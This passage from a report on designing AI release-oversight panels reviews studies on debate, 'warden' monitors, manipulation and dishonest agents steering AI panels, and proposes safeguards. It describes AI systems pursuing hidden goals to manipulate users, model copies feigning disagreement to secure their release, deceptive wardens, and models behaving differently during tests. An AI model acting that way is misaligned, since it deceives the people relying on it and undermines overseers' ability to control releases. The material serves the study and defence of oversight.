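| Two AIs debate, judges take a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Two AIs debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in the three debate conditions were statistically significant, but individual judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time. The voting results come from grouping judges after the experiment, so voting should be tested in its own trial. Weighting votes by confidence did slightly better than simple majority voting, but it would be a poor choice for a panel that might include a strategic participant, because she could gain influence by claiming to be certain.

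Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the groups talked and 62.2% afterwards. The 2017 experiment did find a benefit from discussion, but the judges in this debate had just read the same material and may have had little to tell one another. Overseers who have each run a different test have more to gain from talking. If they have all read the same documents, the organiser might do better to skip the discussion so that a strategic participant can't address the group.

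According to Carro and colleagues, debate tended to help in earlier studies when the debaters could consult a text that the judge couldn't see, but otherwise it didn't consistently beat asking the judge without a debate. Debate also depends on real opposition. The researchers assigned the debaters opposite sides, but two copies of a model that were both trying to get released might only pretend to disagree. The case against release should therefore come from another developer's model or from people whose job is to find faults. Debate also takes up overseers' attention, since much of what they read will support the wrong answer.

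A simpler version is an AI that challenges whatever the group seems to favour. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, added one to text discussions in 12 groups of four, where it posted a counterargument after about every eight messages. Participants became more satisfied with the process and the decision, and neither their workload nor their sense of safety in speaking changed significantly. The researchers measured people's reactions, so the study doesn't show whether their decisions improved. An automatic critic would be useful against a strategic participant who had already won over the majority, but it would help her if she were opposing an honest majority, because it would argue against them too.

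### An AI that warns the overseer

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI adviser called a "warden". This second language model reads a person's conversation with an AI and, after each of the AI's messages, either stays silent or sends the person a private note. It can't block messages or see the first AI's private reasoning, and the person makes the final decision.

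In the experiment, 120 people each made four decisions after talking to an AI: whom to hire, which fund to invest in, which strategy to present to a board, and which computer files to share. In two of the four conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as steering the person towards a fund with high fees. Some participants had the warden throughout and others never had it. The warden ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than the Gemini 3 Flash it watched. The researchers also ran 16,212 simulated conversations with language models in place of people.

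| | Human participants | Simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI with a hidden goal succeeded, no warden | 65.4% | 34.7% |
| AI with a hidden goal succeeded, with warden | 30.4% | 12.3% |
| Fall in good decisions when the AI was honest | 8.6 points | 14.8 points |
| Share of AIs that must be dishonest for the warden to do more good than harm | 20% | 40% |

The last row is calculated from the other figures and treats every bad decision as equally serious. If most AIs are honest, small losses in many conversations can outweigh large gains in a few. But being misled may be much worse than being too cautious. If it were ten times as bad, the warden would be worthwhile for human participants even if only about 2% of the AIs were dishonest.

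Among human participants, the warden reduced the dishonest AI's success by 38 to 45 points in three of the decisions. In hiring, the reduction was only 19 points, which could have been chance, and the warden often mistook an honest discussion of the candidates for manipulation. Some other false alarms did less harm. When the warden objected to giving an honest AI access to a folder, people typically offered to share specific files instead.

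Wardens don't seem to need to be as capable as the AI they watch. In the simulations, the weakest wardens reduced a dishonest AI's success to 13.5%, and the strongest reduced it to 10.8%. Explanations mattered more than the warden's capability. The dishonest AI succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden could explain its concern than when it could only announce a risk. In one simulated scenario, which resembled an oversight panel, a researcher pressed a safety reviewer to approve a model despite three unresolved test findings. The human experiment did not include this scenario.

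### Who oversees the warden?

A dishonest warden would be better placed than most strategic participants to steer people's decisions. It can step in after any of the AI's messages, nobody else can answer its private notes, and people tend to believe it; participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5. Even the honest warden influenced some decisions wrongly. In the investment task, it reinforced some people's wish to avoid the worst outcome and treated an honest AI's advice about average returns as possible manipulation. Wachowiak and colleagues also warn that a warden could be more suspicious of some groups or values than others, and that it has to read private conversations.

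These problems are easier to manage because weak wardens can succeed. A panel could use a small model from a different developer and run it on its own computers, which would also protect privacy. It could record every note for later inspection and test the warden beforehand on conversations known to be honest or dishonest. Different overseers could have different wardens, so that one faulty warden would not mislead the whole panel. The panel would still have to trust whoever chooses the wardens, who has some of a facilitator's power.

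### The cost of suspicion

Warnings can also make overseers ignore good information. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, measured this in a laboratory. In each session, eight students traded in a market and four acted as managers. Only one of three policies was right. Half of the traders could rule out one wrong policy and the other half could rule out the other, so together they had enough information to identify the right one. The managers saw the prices and voted for one of the policies or for no change. The right policy earned them 400 points, a wrong one lost them 400, and no change earned them 100.

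In some rounds, two of the traders could earn more if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. In half of the sessions, everyone knew whether these manipulators were active. In the other half, the managers and the remaining traders knew only that there was a 50% chance that they were.

| Manipulators | Highest price pointed to the right policy | Managers' votes for the right policy |
|---|---|---|
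| None, and everyone knew | 92.9% | 87.5% |
| None, but others were unsure | 95.2% | 71.4% |
| Active, and everyone knew | 75% | 53.1% |
| Active, but others were unsure | 68% | 46.9% |

Suspicion alone did not make the prices less reliable, but managers voted for the right policy 16 percentage points less often. That fall narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.065). Votes for no change rose from 2.4% to 13.1%, which just met the standard. The suspicious managers could have earned an average of 374 points by following the highest price, but their actual votes were worth 237, or 37% less.

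When manipulators were active, managers' votes were worth less than the 100 points they would have got by always choosing no change. Always following the highest market price would still have earned more than 100 points on average. Some managers voted against the market, even when it was right, rather than just ignoring it.

A strategic participant who wants to delay a release may therefore only need to persuade overseers that someone is manipulating them. General warnings about manipulation could do the same damage by accident. Choo and colleagues suggest that controlling who takes part could increase trust as well as reduce manipulation, if decision-makers know about the controls. So identity checks may help even when nobody is trying to infiltrate the panel. A warning about a particular false claim should also do less harm than one that casts doubt on everyone, because overseers can check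 the claim and still use the rest of the evidence.

### Could a panel of AI agents replace people?

Steering is easy to measure in panels of AI agents, because the agents don't get tired or bored and an organiser can run the same panel again with and without a dishonest member. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Believed but Not Said*, using groups of ten agents that discussed factual questions for 16 rounds. In each group, none, one or three of the agents kept arguing for a plausible false answer. After every round, the researchers privately asked each honest agent for its answer.

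With no dishonest agent, 0.6% of the honest agents finished with the false answer. One dishonest agent raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. The first increase, of 44.2 percentage points, is a direct measure of steering by a single participant.

The other honest agents provided little protection. On the same questions, 45.6% of honest agents adopted the false answer when alone with a dishonest one, compared with 39.3% in groups of ten, a difference that could have been due to chance. With three dishonest agents, an honest agent's chance of switching to the false answer in the next round rose from 9% when no other honest agent had switched to 66% when at least five had.

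Reading the conversation would have revealed only part of the problem. With three dishonest agents, honest agents endorsed the false answer in only 19.7% of their messages, but gave it privately after 51.6% of them. Starting with the correct answer did not guarantee resistance either. Two models each answered 85% of one set of questions correctly before the discussion, but one then abandoned 25% of those correct answers and the other abandoned 80%.

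Most of these were small or inexpensive models, and nobody had warned them about a dishonest member or told them to check claims. Stronger models with better instructions might do better. The study also had no human groups, so it doesn't show that people would have resisted more. But it doesn't support the idea that replacing overseers with AI agents would be enough to solve the problem.

An organiser who used AI judges would do better with different models and no pressure to agree. Carro and colleagues found that discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven judges, drawn at random from five AI models, from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of copies of one model did not improve. Requiring three copies of one model to reach a consensus reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Huang and colleagues recommend checking agents' private answers throughout and intervening early, because about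 80% of the eventual damage had occurred by the fourth round. Private ballots during a discussion could give the organiser of a human panel a similar warning.

### The panel of nine, redesigned

The original panel reported scores in the open and took their mean. A redesigned panel could work like this:

1. An outside body checks the identities of a list of qualified reviewers, draws nine at random and pays them enough that most accept. It tells them what checks it has made.
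2. Each overseer questions the model alone and runs a different test. A warden from another developer watches the conversation, and the panel keeps a record of its notes.
3. Each overseer submits a sealed score from 0 to 10 with written reasons. The organiser circulates all the scores and reasons without names, along with the developer's case for release and an independent team's case against it.
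4. The overseers discuss the evidence in three separate rooms, with equal speaking time.
5. They submit sealed final scores, and the company blocks the model if the median is 7 or more. If the first ballot would have blocked the model but the final one would release it, the company must run another test first.

| Position of influence | What the changes close | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Voter | Timing a ballot to influence others, and most gains from an extreme score | A false score when the other eight are evenly split |
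| Speaker | Extra speaking time, and live access to all eight colleagues | False arguments, spoken to two colleagues or written to all eight |
| Facilitator | Falsifying the summary, because everyone can check the scores | Choosing the reviewers, the tests, the wardens and the threshold |
| Operator of false accounts | Holding several seats under different names | Bribing real reviewers, or writing their arguments for them |
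| AI being judged | Being the only advocate, and facing overseers who have no other evidence | Behaving differently during tests, or misleading every overseer in the same way |

On the original panel, whose honest scores were 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9, an overseer who believed 8 could get the model released by reporting 0. In the redesigned panel, the same lie leaves the median at 7, and the company blocks the model. But if she also persuades one of the overseers at 7 to lower their score to 6, the median falls to 6 and the company releases the model.

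The extra test is for that case. The first ballot would have blocked the model, so the company can't release it because of the discussion alone. The rule would also delay a safe model whenever an honest overseer talked her colleagues out of a groundless fear, and someone who wanted a delay could try to cause one by exaggerating the risk on the first ballot. A company that considers a wrongful release much worse than a few weeks' wait should accept these delays.
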